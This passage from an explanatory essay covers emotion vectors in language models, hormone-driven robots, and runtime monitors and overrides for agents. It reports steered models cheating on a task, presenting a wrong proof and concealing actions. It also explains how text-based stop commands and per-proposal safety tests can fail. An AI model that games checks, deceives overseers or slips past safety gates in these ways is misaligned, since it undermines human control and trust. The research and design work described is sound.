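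Slow learning can also shift these states. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the model before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. After training, vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" were more active just before its replies, and vectors such as "playful" and "enthusiastic" were less active. The shift was similar for neutral and upsetting questions, so training seems to have changed the model's baseline more than its reactions to particular events.

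### The same map in other models

Several groups have looked for emotion vectors in open-weight models. Most have checked whether the vectors are organized like human emotions, with valence and arousal as the main dimensions. In Claude, the dimension along which the vectors varied most had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal.

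Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) follows the procedure most closely. It used Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without assistant training, and 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Valence matched at 0.72. Arousal matched at 0.67, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found valence correlations of 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 in Apertus-8B. Gemma-4-E4B represents valence in its early layers, while Apertus-8B builds it up gradually. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports valence and arousal dimensions in three more models.

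The map therefore seems to be common, but finding it reveals little about how models make decisions. Any model that writes convincing fiction must represent grief as closer to sadness than to joy, whether or not this affects what it does as an assistant. Hollowell found much of the map in the fixed lists of numbers that Gemma assigns to single tokens before it processes a sentence. In those lists, valence correlated with human ratings at 0.48, but arousal at only 0.18. Sofroniew and colleagues expected to find such a map and treat it mainly as a check on their vectors.

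In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered three open models, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, along the dimensions of valence and arousal, and could make them refuse requests or flatter users more or less often. They propose an explanation they call *lexical mediation*. Under this explanation, words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer lie in different parts of the valence-arousal space, so steering directly changes how likely the model is to write them.

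Suppose a model has a 60% chance of beginning its reply with a refusal and a 40% chance of beginning with an agreement. If steering lowers the refusal's score by 1, the chance of refusal falls to 36% at a temperature of 1. The rest of the reply is usually consistent with its opening, so a small change in one word's score could cause a large change in behaviour, even if the way the model evaluates the request stays the same.

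Lexical mediation, in which steering affects a decision by changing the model's wording, fits refusals better than it fits cheating in calm-sounding text. On the adding task, "desperate" steering led to an elaborate workaround, but the text contained no desperate words. A slight early change in wording might still have led the model to reason towards the shortcut. Researchers could test this by steering only the first few sentences.

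### Do the vectors reorganise anything?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) doubt that Claude's vectors should be called "functional emotions", the term Sofroniew and colleagues use. In Goldenberg and Gross's view, emotions serve to interpret a situation in light of a person's concerns and to reorganise how the person processes everything else. When someone is afraid, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body prepares for action, and these changes last until the threat is over.

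Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude's vectors partly serve the first function. On the second, they argue that the vectors change what the model writes, as any other part of the context might, but don't change the structure of the computation. They would want to see sustained changes in attention, processing speed and motivation, but they don't require a body or conscious feeling.

They also find the vectors suspiciously uniform, because brain scans of people with the same emotion vary a lot between individuals and situations. But averaging 1,200 stories produces one vector per emotion however much the stories differ, so the method could not reveal variation within an emotion. The vectors do respond to the right kinds of passage in new documents, so there is some real consistency.

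The evidence on Goldenberg and Gross's three criteria is uneven. They state that attention does not narrow, which the steering results don't establish. The results show what the model chose and wrote, but not whether steering changed which earlier tokens it drew on. Researchers could test this by comparing the network's attention with and without steering.

The network does much the same computation for every token, but a model that reasons in writing can take more or less time to act, because it can produce a few sentences or several pages first. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes experiments in which emotion vectors changed how much the model deliberated. Steering towards negative emotions made it stop and think, and it took fewer destructive actions, while steering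 towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common. The effect of negative emotions on deliberation was the opposite of what Goldenberg and Gross describe for fear in people.

Evidence on motivation comes from the preference test, where steering changed what the model picked, and from an agent study, where it affected several stages of a task. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Qwen3-8B with a planner, a decider that judges plans and answers, and an executor. They steered it along valence, arousal and dominance (here, a sense of being in control) on scales from −10 to 10. At a valence of −3, the agent produced workable plans 33% more often than in the neutral state. At an arousal of +3, it revised its plans 46% less often. The executor changed least because it mostly operated tools.

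Moderate settings usually worked best, and performance dropped towards the extremes. Any strong disturbance of a network might have this effect, so the researchers repeated one test, on logic problems, using randomly chosen features of the network's activity. Performance then varied about 71% less, so disturbance alone probably explains only a small part of the pattern.

These changes are broad enough to be hard to dismiss as a shift in the next word. But the researchers applied the same steering throughout, to a network that all three parts of the agent share, so changes in several parts are not surprising. For the emotion to reorganise processing in Goldenberg and Gross's sense, events during the task would have to raise the state, and the raised state would have to change how the agent plans. The adding task shows "desperate" rising in this way, and the steering results show what a raised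 level does. No experiment described here follows the whole chain in a single unsteered run, for example by blocking the rise after a failed check and seeing whether the model still cheats.

Their objection is strongest on duration, because the vectors follow the local text, whereas a person's fear lasts for a while. Sofroniew and colleagues had already suggested in the original study that persistence may be the wrong test for a network that can look up earlier text when needed. A state can also help explain decisions without meeting all of the psychologists' criteria. The valve robot's alarm, for example, can outweigh the planner even though it doesn't narrow anything and lasts only as long as the heat.

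### Emotions or situations?

Peiris suggests that the vectors may instead track situations. An agent that has run out of options is in a different situation from one with a clear path, and people describe both situations with emotional words. A vector built from stories about desperation would then represent having few options left, and "desperation" would be only a label for that situation.

An episode in the safety report seems to favour this interpretation, but it doesn't clearly distinguish between the two. The model was trying to prove something unprovable, and its "desperate" reading rose as its honest attempts failed. The reading fell when the model settled on a trivial trick, rose briefly when it doubted the trick, and gave way to "hopeful" and "satisfied" as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds this satisfaction odd for an emotion, since the model had achieved nothing. But Frijda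 described emotions as coming from an assessment of a situation, and people are also satisfied with wrong proofs as long as they believe them.

Vectors unrelated to emotion provide a better argument. In the same report, a vector for the character trait "perfectionist" made the model more careful, as the vector for "paranoid" did. Both vectors may be linked to situations that call for caution.

As a direct test, Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where the model concealed what it was doing. Anthropic had already analysed these episodes using features that a separate network finds in the model's activity without starting from a list of emotions. If the emotion readings stayed flat while the features for concealment were active, the emotion vectors would be missing something important for the decision.

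The difference matters in practice because, if situations drive the behaviour, steering towards "calm" might improve the tone without changing the decision. In Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, steering also changed the decision, so the vectors at least overlap with whatever causes cheating and threats. The overlap could be smaller for other kinds of misconduct.

### Emotional text without steering

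In practice, an agent is more likely to encounter emotion in its conversation than through steering. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, tested whether emotion in the conversation affects later choices. They used the Iowa Gambling Task, the card game that Dancy and Schwartz modelled in ACT-R. Four open models each wrote a short scene meant to evoke an emotion, such as anger, without naming it. The scene stayed in the conversation while the model played 100 rounds. Each model played as three kinds of agent. One saw only the record of past rounds, one also wrote out its reasoning, and one kept notes on what it had learned.

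On average, the emotion made no significant difference to how well the agents played, whereas an earlier study in people found that a happy mood improved play in the early rounds. Anger had an effect in some combinations of model and agent. With the simplest agent, it made Qwen2.5-7B settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier (p = 0.0003), which would remain significant after correcting for all twelve combinations. But it made GPT-oss-20b settle later with the same agent, and neither change reliably led to better or worse choices afterwards.

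*Deal Me Maybe* (2026), which used prompts to give buyer and seller agents emotions, also found that the size of the effect depended on the model. A finding about anger in one model may therefore not hold in another.

These effects are much weaker than those of steering, probably because steering adds the emotion to the model's activations at every token. A scene at the start of a conversation matters only if the model attends to it later, and the scene has little bearing on a game about four decks of cards. The difference could also arise because the models were much smaller than Claude and the card game offered no way to cheat or threaten anyone. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing steering and emotional text in the same model on the same task.

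### Emotion readings that help choose a skill

Lin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion2Skill*, use emotion vectors as an input to the agent's own choices. Their agent has a library of skills, which are written procedures for tasks such as heating an object or comparing prices. Before it picks one, the system does the following:

1. It reads the model's activity along 27 emotion directions.
2. A small trained network converts the readings into one of twelve ready-made descriptions of the agent's state, with a confidence between 0 and 1.
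3. If the confidence is at least 0.3, the system adds the description to the prompt. Otherwise it leaves it out.
4. The model reads the prompt and picks a skill.

The system gives the emotion readings to the model as text, with no set weight, and the model determines how much they count. In one household task, the agent was about to heat something too early, and the added description led it to check the appliance first. The readings also guide slower learning, because the system marks the steps where they change abruptly and uses those steps to rewrite skills that often fail.

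With Qwen3-8B as the model, the versions completed these shares of the household tasks:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 53.1% |
| Trace2Skill, the best rival without emotion readings | 47.4% |
| Full system with the confidence threshold raised to 0.9 | 41.4% |
| General readings of the network's activity instead of emotions | 32.8% |
| Emotion readings shuffled between situations | 24.2% |

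Shuffling lowered performance by 29 percentage points, but this drop overstates how much the readings help, because a misleading description can be worse than none. Setting the threshold at 0.9, which keeps only the most confident descriptions, gives a fairer comparison and suggests a benefit of about 12 points.

The emotion system's lead over Trace2Skill is less secure, because it appeared at only one of the four thresholds Lin and colleagues tried. At the other three, the system completed between 41% and 43% of the tasks, fewer than Trace2Skill. With the larger Qwen3-14B, it led again at the same threshold (57.0% against 52.1%), but the gains came from different tasks. On tasks that involve examining an object, the emotion system was 34 points ahead with the small model and 22 points behind with the large one.

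It is also unclear whether the readings help because they are about emotion. When Lin and colleagues tested the vectors on comments that people had labelled with the same 27 emotions, the strongest reading matched a label only 37% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. The readings could be useful because they indicate whether the task is going well, which would fit Peiris's view that such vectors track situations. Comparing the emotion vectors with vectors built from stories about being stuck, making progress or running out of time would help settle this.

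## What changing weights do to predictability

Suppose an engineer can read the valve robot's weights and wants to predict whether it will leave at the next alarm. How much the reading helps depends on the weight's value. In the earlier example with FLEE and STAY, the robot is equally likely to flee or stay at an emotional weight w of 0.467. If the engineer knows w only to within 0.05 at that point, the chance of fleeing at a temperature of 0.1 could be anywhere from 32% to 68%. Around w = 0.8, the same uncertainty gives a range of 98.6% to 99.7%.

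A robot dominated by its alarm or its planner is easier to forecast than one whose tendencies are nearly balanced. Forecasting becomes difficult while the weight w is crossing between them. Suppose w rises by 0.02 per second as the room heats up, and the engineer's reading is five seconds old. If the reading is 0.467, the engineer expects a 50% chance that the robot will flee, but w has already reached 0.567, where the chance is 82%.

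The temperature determines how much a better reading would help:

| Temperature | P(FLEE) for w = 0.467 ± 0.05 | P(FLEE) for w = 0.8 ± 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% to 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 32% to 68% | 98.6% to 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 46% to 54% | 70% to 76% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the engineer knows the probability at the flip point quite well, but it is close to one half, and a more precise reading of w would change little. At 0.02, nearly all the uncertainty comes from error in the reading. Where arousal lowers the temperature, it therefore makes the robot more predictable for an engineer who can measure w precisely, but near the flip point it doesn't help one who can't.

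Predictability also depends on whether the forecast is for a single choice or a series of choices. At w = 0.8 and a temperature of 0.1, the robot flees 99.3% of the time, yet over a hundred alarms there is a 49% chance that it stays at least once. At the flip point, the robot is equally likely to flee or stay at each alarm, but over a thousand alarms it will very probably flee between 470 and 530 times if the weight stays constant.

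### Moods, thresholds and latches

A robot whose weights changed with every sensor reading would keep turning back on its way to a door. Designers therefore often make an agent's state persist, which steadies its behaviour but also makes that behaviour depend on the past.

Borotschnig suggests adding a mood to the emotional controller, in the form of a running average:

new mood = γ × old mood + (1 − γ) × current emotion

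The retention γ lies between 0.9 and 0.99, so an emotion's contribution to the mood halves every 7 to 69 steps. A single faulty reading moves the mood only 10% of the way toward the new emotion when γ is 0.9, and 1% when γ is 0.99.

Suppose two robots have these two retentions, and both register a fear of 1 for ten steps and then 0. The first robot's mood climbs to 0.65 and the second's to 0.10. Twenty steps after the scare ends, both moods are at 0.08, but after another twenty, the first has dropped to 0.01 while the second is still at 0.06. To forecast either robot's mood, an engineer has to know the robot's retention as well as the mood's present value.

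Borotschnig's design limits how far back the engineer has to look. The mood stays in the controller and never enters the stored episodes, and its retention has a fixed upper limit that an auditor can check. An emotion's contribution fades to 1% of its original size after 44 steps at a retention of 0.9, and after 458 steps at 0.99.

Psi theory's selection threshold protects the current motive instead of averaging over past ones. Suppose the threshold is 0.10, and the products of need and expected success are 0.40 for water and 0.35 for fuel. An agent already looking for fuel carries on, because water leads by only 0.05, and an agent already looking for water also carries on. The two agents have identical needs and surroundings but walk in different directions, and they will do so for as long as the products stay within 0.10 of each other. This dependence on how a system reached its present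 situation is called *hysteresis*. The threshold also depends on how urgent the need is and differs between individuals, so the range in which an agent's history determines its choice can widen or narrow.

*The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection* (Bryson, 2008) describes a similar device called a latch. It has two thresholds and one remembered bit. A drive such as hunger starts to influence behaviour when it rises above the upper threshold and stops when it falls below the lower one. Between the thresholds, the bit records whether the drive is active. Without a latch, an agent eats just enough to make thirst the stronger need, drinks just enough to make hunger stronger again, and wastes time switching.

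The latch caused a problem in Bryson's simulated monkeys when they were interrupted. If a monkey lost its grooming partner when it was nearly satisfied, it might search for a new partner for five minutes and then groom for only five seconds more. Bryson's remedy is a flexible latch, which lets the agent reconsider its goals after an interruption. The simulations measured how much time agents had left for low-priority activities after meeting their basic needs. Latched agents always had more time left than unlatched ones, but interruptions removed much of this advantage for strictly latched agents, and flexible latching reduced the loss. The flexible latch should also make the agent easier to predict, because after an interruption an observer can work from its current drives and ignore what it was doing before.

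The past can also change how strongly an agent reacts to new events. Bryson describes an animated face, developed with Tanguy and Willis, in which the same six events produced quite different emotions depending on whether the character started in a good, neutral or bad mood. An event that causes anger has less effect in a good mood, and rapid changes of emotion make the mood worse. The programmers set many of these effects by hand to make the face believable, and Bryson does not offer them as scientific evidence. Still, the example shows that an observer can't predict such an agent from a log of events alone, even if the log is complete from the moment the observer arrives.

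### A weight that sustains itself

A mood fades if nothing renews it, but a weight can also feed on itself. A frightened robot might check for threats more often, find more things that could be threats, and become more frightened. The following equation illustrates what such feedback can do, though it is a toy model and none of the architectures described so far uses it:

dw/dt = −w + sigmoid(k(w − 0.5) + s)

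Here w is the weight on emotion. The sigmoid is the S-shaped function that the two-option softmax reduces to, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The first term pulls the weight towards zero, and the second raises it by an amount that depends on the weight itself. The stimulus s is positive for alarming events and negative for reassuring ones, and k is the strength of the feedback.

The sigmoid term rises by at most k/4 for each unit that w rises. If k is below 4, a rise in w cannot sustain itself, so w has a single resting value for each s. The robot may react slowly, but its history stops mattering if the stimulus stays constant for long enough. If k is above 4, w can have two stable resting values for the same stimulus.

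With k = 8, emotion takes over when s exceeds 1.07 and lets go only when s falls below −1.07. Suppose the stimulus slowly rises, returns to zero and then becomes reassuring. If the robot has time to settle at each level, and the scores for FLEE and STAY and the temperature of 0.1 stay as before, it behaves like this:

| Stage | Stimulus s | Resting weight on emotion | P(FLEE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 0 | 0.02 | 0.1% |
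| Stimulus rising | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.4% |
| Just past the upper threshold | 1.1 | 0.99 | over 99% |
| Alarm over | 0 | 0.98 | over 99% |
| Reassurance | −1.0 | 0.90 | over 99% |
| Just past the lower threshold | −1.1 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

The stimulus is zero and the scores are the same before and after the alarm, but the robot almost always stays before it and almost always flees after it. Within either state its behaviour is very predictable, because small disturbances to the weight die out. An engineer who had watched the robot for a month before the alarm could have predicted nearly all its choices up to that point, but would be wrong about nearly all of them afterwards.

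The robot's behaviour also gives little warning of the change. One time unit here is the time in which a disturbance would shrink by 63% without feedback. If s jumps from 0 to 1.1 and stays there, w takes about 25 time units to reach 0.5. For 16 of those units, w is between 0.10 and 0.20, and the robot still flees less than 2% of the time. If s jumps to 2, w reaches 0.5 in just over two units.

The stimulus's duration therefore matters as well as its strength. A stimulus of 2 that lasts two units raises w only to about 0.40, and w then falls back to 0.02. If the stimulus lasts three units, w passes 0.5 and keeps climbing after the stimulus ends. A welder who works near the sensor slightly longer than usual could therefore leave the robot fearful indefinitely, even though shorter jobs had no lasting effect.

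### Robots with artificial hormones

Since 2004, researchers at the University of Hertfordshire have given small robots simulated hormones that change how the robots select actions. In a paper in the 2005 AISB symposium volume *Agents that Want and Like*, Orlando Avila-García and Lola Cañamero describe two such experiments.

In the first experiment, which they had reported in detail in 2004, two Lego robots shared an arena one metre square with patches that stood for heat and food. Each robot had to keep up its temperature and energy. It calculated the strength of each motivation from the deficit and from how strongly it sensed the matching resource:

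motivation = deficit + deficit × α × cue

The factor α is the weight on what the robot senses. Suppose a robot's energy deficit is 0.6 with no food in sight, and its temperature deficit is 0.4 while it stands on a heat patch with a cue of 1. If α is 1, warming up scores 0.8 and looking for food scores 0.6, so the robot stays. If α is below 0.5, the robot leaves to look for food.

A robot with a constant α did well alone but had problems when it faced a rival. It sometimes kept using one resource until it died for lack of the other, meaning that one of its simulated variables reached its limit. The rival could also push it off a patch. Avila-García and Cañamero therefore added a hormone whose level was the sum of the robot's risk of death and how clearly it sensed the rival. As the hormone rose, α fell, so a robot in danger gave more weight to what it lacked and less to what was in front of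 it.

The hormone could also switch off the robot's response to its bumpers when it faced the rival. A robot with no serious deficits then ignored the collision and pushed the rival away, while one at some risk of dying kept its normal response and backed off. An onlooker who cannot see these deficits might describe the same robot as aggressive in one encounter and fearful in the next. Over 16 runs of about five minutes each, robots with the hormone recovered a more stable and viable cycle of activities.

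The second experiment added a predator robot that chased the prey and damaged it by bumping into it. The prey could repair itself at a nest. The prey's forward-pointing sensor seldom detected the predator, so a response that lasted only as long as each sighting would have had little effect. Each sighting therefore released a hormone that decayed by 2% per step, halving in 34 steps, or about nine seconds. At its maximum, the hormone added 0.5 to the damage the prey registered, even if the prey was unharmed.

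Suppose an unharmed prey robot has an energy deficit of 0.3 when the predator disappears and the hormone is at its maximum. If nothing else changes and no resource is in view, the registered damage stays above 0.3 for about 25 steps, so the robot heads toward the nest for six or seven seconds afterwards. The hormone here strengthens a signal, whereas in the first experiment it changed the weight α.

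In 16 runs of 1,600 steps, prey robots with the hormone spent significantly more time looking for the nest and recovering in it than prey without the hormone, and they interrupted feeding and warming up more often. They also stayed viable more reliably. An observer who had missed the predator sighting would think a hungry robot leaving its food was malfunctioning.

In both experiments, the hormone changed only the inputs to the mechanism that chose between motivations, and the mechanism itself stayed the same. *A Bottom-Up Investigation of Emotional Modulation in Competitive Scenarios* (Cañamero and Avila-García, 2007) therefore treats this kind of emotional influence as a modulation of perception. An engineer who examined only the selection rule could not tell why the behaviour had changed.

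Later work suggests that the benefit depends on the setting. O'Bryne (2013), in *Emotions, Motivation-Based Action Selection and Dynamic Environments*, built Lego prey robots that released hormone amounts of 0, 25, 50 or 100, and varied the robots' sensing range. O'Bryne measured life span, how well each robot met its needs overall, how evenly it met them, and how it managed the risk of death. Performance varied with the hormone, the robot's body and the arena, so results from one robot do not reliably predict how another will perform with the same hormone. *The effects of stress and predation on pain perception in robots* found that letting a simulated stress hormone, cortisol, alter a robot's perception of pain was an advantage when there were many predators but less adaptive when there were few.

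### A robot that stayed stressed

*A Robot Model of Stress-Induced Compulsive Behavior* (Lewis and Cañamero, 2019) describes the closest physical counterpart to the feedback model, a small wheeled robot used to study how stress might sustain compulsions in people. The robot had to maintain its energy, its physical integrity and its "integument", a variable like the condition of fur or feathers, which it restored by grooming against a post. Each variable ran from 0 to 1,000, and the robot died if its energy or integrity reached zero.

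The robot treated any value inside a target range as satisfactory, and stress narrowed that range. The range was centred on 1,000 for energy and 1,150 for the integument. The robot could never reach 1,150, but Lewis and Cañamero chose it because their earlier work suggested that an unreachable target could help a robot make fuller use of a grooming post. At a stress level of 400, an integument of 1,000 was just high enough. At 500, the minimum rose to 1,025, and at stress levels of 1,000 or more it was 1,150, so even perfect grooming left a deficit of 150.

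High stress made the robot register larger deficits, which released more stress hormone. Lewis and Cañamero suggest that this loop may explain why high stress tended to sustain itself. Low stress also tended to sustain itself, which they attribute to the robot's behaviour as it corrected its deficits.

They tested the robot in six runs of up to 20 minutes. In five of them, they trapped it under a plastic container on a food patch until its stress exceeded 1,200, and then removed the container. In four of these five runs, they later lifted the robot away from the grooming post under different conditions:

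| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| No trapping | Survived, with stress near its starting level for most of the run |
| Trapping only | Stress stayed high and the robot groomed until it ran out of energy, at 17 minutes 27 seconds |
| Moved away when the integument reached 1,000 | Stress fell, and after about 14 minutes the robot stopped grooming by itself |
| Moved away when energy fell below 300 during grooming | Survived, but stress stayed high |
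| Moved away whenever it began to groom | Survived, but stress climbed to 1,804 |
| Moved away when the integument exceeded 800 | Stress fell more slowly but ended below its starting level, and energy never dropped below 400 |

The container was gone for most of the second run, so the robot was in the same arena as in the first, with the same program, but it died. Someone who arrived after the experimenters had removed the container could not have told from the arena which outcome to expect, but could have told from the data the robot transmitted. It sent the stress level, the other variables and the active behaviours to a computer every 250 milliseconds, and this log showed persistently high stress well before the energy ran out. Grooming alone was not a warning sign, because a healthy robot grooms too.

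Each treatment had only one run, and Lewis and Cañamero call the results preliminary. A robot that happens to miss a food patch can also run out of energy, so the death in the second run is weak evidence by itself. The stress levels are stronger evidence because they stayed high in some runs long after the trapping and came down in others where the robot was allowed to restore most of its integument. Repeated runs with different amounts of trapping would show whether there is a sharp threshold, as in the toy model, or a gradual change.

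### What an observer has to know

To predict the robot's next choice, an engineer needs the current weights, the strength of each tendency's signal, and the temperature. For example, at a weight of 0.8 on emotion and a temperature of 0.1, the valve robot flees 99% of the time. If the alarm's scores drop to a quarter of their usual size, it flees only 55% of the time.

To predict the agent's next choice, the engineer also needs to know its history, unless they can read every variable that carries the past forward, such as a mood average, a latch's bit or a hormone level. Earlier events can affect the choice only through these variables, so an engineer who can read them all doesn't need the history. In people, researchers cannot read any of these variables and have to infer even the weights from many choices.

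The amount of history needed for prediction depends on the design. For the prey robot, a record of the last half-minute could reasonably substitute for the hormone level, since 90% of any release decays within 114 steps. For the toy model with k = 8, no fixed period is enough, because a single alarm last month could still be keeping the weight at 0.98.

Forecasting choices further ahead also requires the update rule, which determines how the weights and other variables change, and some idea of what will happen to the agent in the meantime. Even a perfect rule doesn't help much close to a threshold. In the toy model, a calm robot under a constant stimulus of 1.05 settles at a weight of 0.12 and nearly always stays, while one under 1.10 settles at 0.99 and nearly always flees. An engineer who can measure the stimulus only to within 0.05 may be unable to tell which will happen.

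Memory adds another source of change. Borotschnig's controller keeps its gains constant while it is in use, but a proposed extension would reorganise its memory offline, somewhat like sleep, by deleting near-duplicate episodes and revising how successful past actions seem given what happened later. If the valve robot ran this overnight, it might treat the east door differently in the morning, even though nothing had happened since the evening and every gain was the same. The engineer would need a new copy of the memory after each pass.

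An engineer can store an unusually complete history for a language model, because the text so far contains everything from the past that can affect its later decisions. But the engineer has no short update rule like the ones for the robots, so they generally have to run the model to find out how an earlier passage will affect a later decision.

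## Keeping control of an agent whose weights change

Even if an engineer can't predict when the valve robot will flee, they can restrict the effects of its changing weights. They can limit the weights, fix the parameters that determine them, install an override that takes no part in the competition, or monitor the robot's internal state and step in when necessary. A weight that makes the robot more cautious when it is uncertain can also serve as a safeguard.

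### Limits on weights, signals and temperature

In the example with FLEE and STAY, suppose the designer caps the emotional weight w at 0.4. With the original scores and a temperature of 0.1, the chance of fleeing can't exceed 27%. But this holds only while the other numbers stay the same:

| Change, with w at its cap of 0.4 | P(FLEE) |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| The alarm's score for FLEE rises from 1.0 to 3.0 | 99.9% |
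| The planner's score for STAY falls from 0.8 to 0.2 | 93% |
| The temperature rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 45% |

The cap fails in the second row because effective influence is weight times signal. The designer can fix this by clipping every score to between 0 and 1. The alarm can then add at most w to FLEE's lead, so STAY remains ahead whenever the planner prefers it by more than w/(1 − w). When w is 0.4, that threshold is 0.67, and the planner in the example prefers staying by 0.7. In the worst case, the alarm scores FLEE at 1 and STAY at 0, and the robot flees 45% of the time.

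The third row shows why the planner needs protection too. If the alarm takes processor time from the planner, as under Frijda's control precedence, the planner's preference may fall below 0.67. A guaranteed share of processor time would help prevent this.

Even when all these limits hold, they only change the probability that the robot leaves. At 27% per alarm, the robot has a 96% chance of leaving at least once in ten alarms. If it must never leave, the designer has to remove FLEE from the options before softmax picks one.

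A designer can also limit how fast a weight moves. If w can change by at most 0.005 per second, a reading that is five seconds old is wrong by at most 0.025. When the reading is at the flip point of 0.467, the chance of fleeing is therefore between 41% and 59%. But the robot also reacts more slowly to a real fire. Capping the alarm has a similar drawback. If the planner hasn't noticed that the ceiling is about to collapse, the robot will usually stay under it.

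### Frozen parameters and readable variables

Borotschnig keeps the controller's gains constant while it runs and restricts how its parts communicate. These restrictions are meant to exclude features that major theories associate with consciousness, but they also make decisions easier to trace. Each channel between modules carries one kind of signal for one purpose. For example, the alarm might send the action selector a number between 0 and 1, but not a passage of text that the planner and the memory could each use in their own way. An engineer could then list everything the alarm can send.

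Learning stays within each module, so errors in one module don't retrain another. The agent may report "fear=0.8" externally, but it must not use the report as an input to scoring, memory or learning. Otherwise, a high reading could help keep later readings high. Emotion2Skill, the agent that uses emotion readings to pick skills, is designed to write the readings into its own prompt, which breaks this rule.

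The agent's behaviour can change even when its gains are constant, because it continues to store emotionally labelled episodes. The designer could clip these labels as well, to keep one odd episode from dominating the robot's behaviour, but it would then learn too little from a single serious accident. In the earlier example, a label of −10 made the robot avoid the east door after one bad experience. With labels clipped at −1, it would go back to the blocked passage.

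Engineers may also be able to read a variable without being able to tell what caused it. The memory in Borotschnig's design outputs a combined "hunch", consisting of an emotional state and a bias towards certain behaviour, without the episodes behind it. An engineer who sees a strong bias towards withdrawing won't know that it came from the pump-room fire unless the memory module logs what it retrieves.

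Legible emotion labels are necessary for this kind of oversight, but they aren't sufficient for alignment, meaning that the agent pursues what its designers want. The labels also have to be accurate. Borotschnig's definition of emotion-like control excludes a variable that somebody has merely named "fear". Even an accurate fear reading of 0.1 provides no reassurance if the planner leaves the valve open because its designer set the penalty for leaks too low.

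### Overrides outside the competition

Suppose a stop command works like another tendency and adds 2.0 to the score for HALT, which no other tendency adds to. If the alarm's score for FLEE is 3.0 and w is 0.4, FLEE totals 1.26, and the robot halts 99.9% of the time. If w rises to 0.9, FLEE totals 2.71, and the robot halts less than once in a thousand times. The command fails when the alarm is strongest, which is probably when the operator needs it most. A stop instruction written into a language model's conversation has a similar weakness, because it is more text for the network to weigh. Shutting down the program that runs the network doesn't depend on how the network weighs that text.

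A reliable override therefore acts between the chosen action and the motors. The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which has a capable but unproven controller, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In a related method, *shielding*, a protective layer replaces individual unsafe commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the purpose is to limit the learned controller's authority without having to verify the controller itself.

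Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a version for neural networks that runs on a single chip. A *hypervisor*, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines, keeps the network in one virtual machine. The other contains the monitor and the backup controller, and handles the sensors and motors. If the network's output is dangerous or too late, the monitor disconnects the network. In tests on a rover and on a pole balanced by a rotating arm, the backup prevented failures caused by the network.

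The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. Suppose the valve robot's backup needs 20 seconds to reach the exit, and the room will become impassable in 50 seconds. The monitor can then leave the robot at the valve for at most 30 seconds, which is too short for the 40-second job. A cautious proof makes the robot less useful by reducing this time further. If the designers can prove only that the backup gets out within 30 seconds, the robot has 20 seconds to work.

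Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to regain some of this lost room by giving the system several backup controllers and calculating, as it runs, the states from which they can still recover. The system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

Overrides can also cause problems by switching too often. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable, and suggest either separate thresholds for switching away and back or a gradual blend. With separate thresholds, as with Bryson's latch, the robot's recent history affects which controller is in charge. Blending needs care because a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe, as the example of the robot steering around a pillar showed.

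### A guarantee that ignores the weights

An override for an agent with changing weights must still work when the agent starts behaving differently. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved that this is possible in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. In their design, a gate computes a set of permitted actions. If the agent proposes one of them, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a backup takes over. The guarantee requires that the agent can control the motors only through the gate and that the designers have certified the backup in advance.

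The chance of a safety violation is then at most the sum of the gate's risks at each decision, plus the certificate's remaining risk. If the gate has a one-in-a-million chance of permitting an unsafe action at each decision, and the certificate leaves a risk of 0.5%, the limit over 10,000 decisions is 1.5%. This limit doesn't depend on the agent's weights, so it would stay at 1.5% even if they jumped to any value or an adversary replaced the whole agent halfway through. Only performance would suffer, because a robot that keeps proposing forbidden actions spends its time in backup mode and never closes the valve.

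The gate has to certify the whole set of permitted actions together. Wan and colleagues show how a common alternative, testing each proposal separately, fails. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe action. If the agent can try again after every rejection, and the tests' errors are independent, the chance that some unsafe proposal gets through is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. This could happen even if the agent isn't trying to beat the gate, for example if an alarm with a high weight leads it to propose one way out of the room after another.

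Better design can't fully remove a second weakness, which comes from the sensors. Suppose two situations call for different safe decisions. Wan and colleagues prove that:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the risk that the gate permits something unsafe, β is how often it may be needlessly restrictive, and δ measures how well the readings separate the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose staying at the valve is safe next to a welding torch but not in a fire, and the sensors can't tell the two apart. If the gate should permit staying in 90% of torch cases, it will also permit staying in at least 90% of fires. If a smoke detector raises δ to 0.6, that minimum drops to 30%. A gate that shares the alarm's heat sensor can be wrong at the same time as the alarm, so it should have its own sensors.

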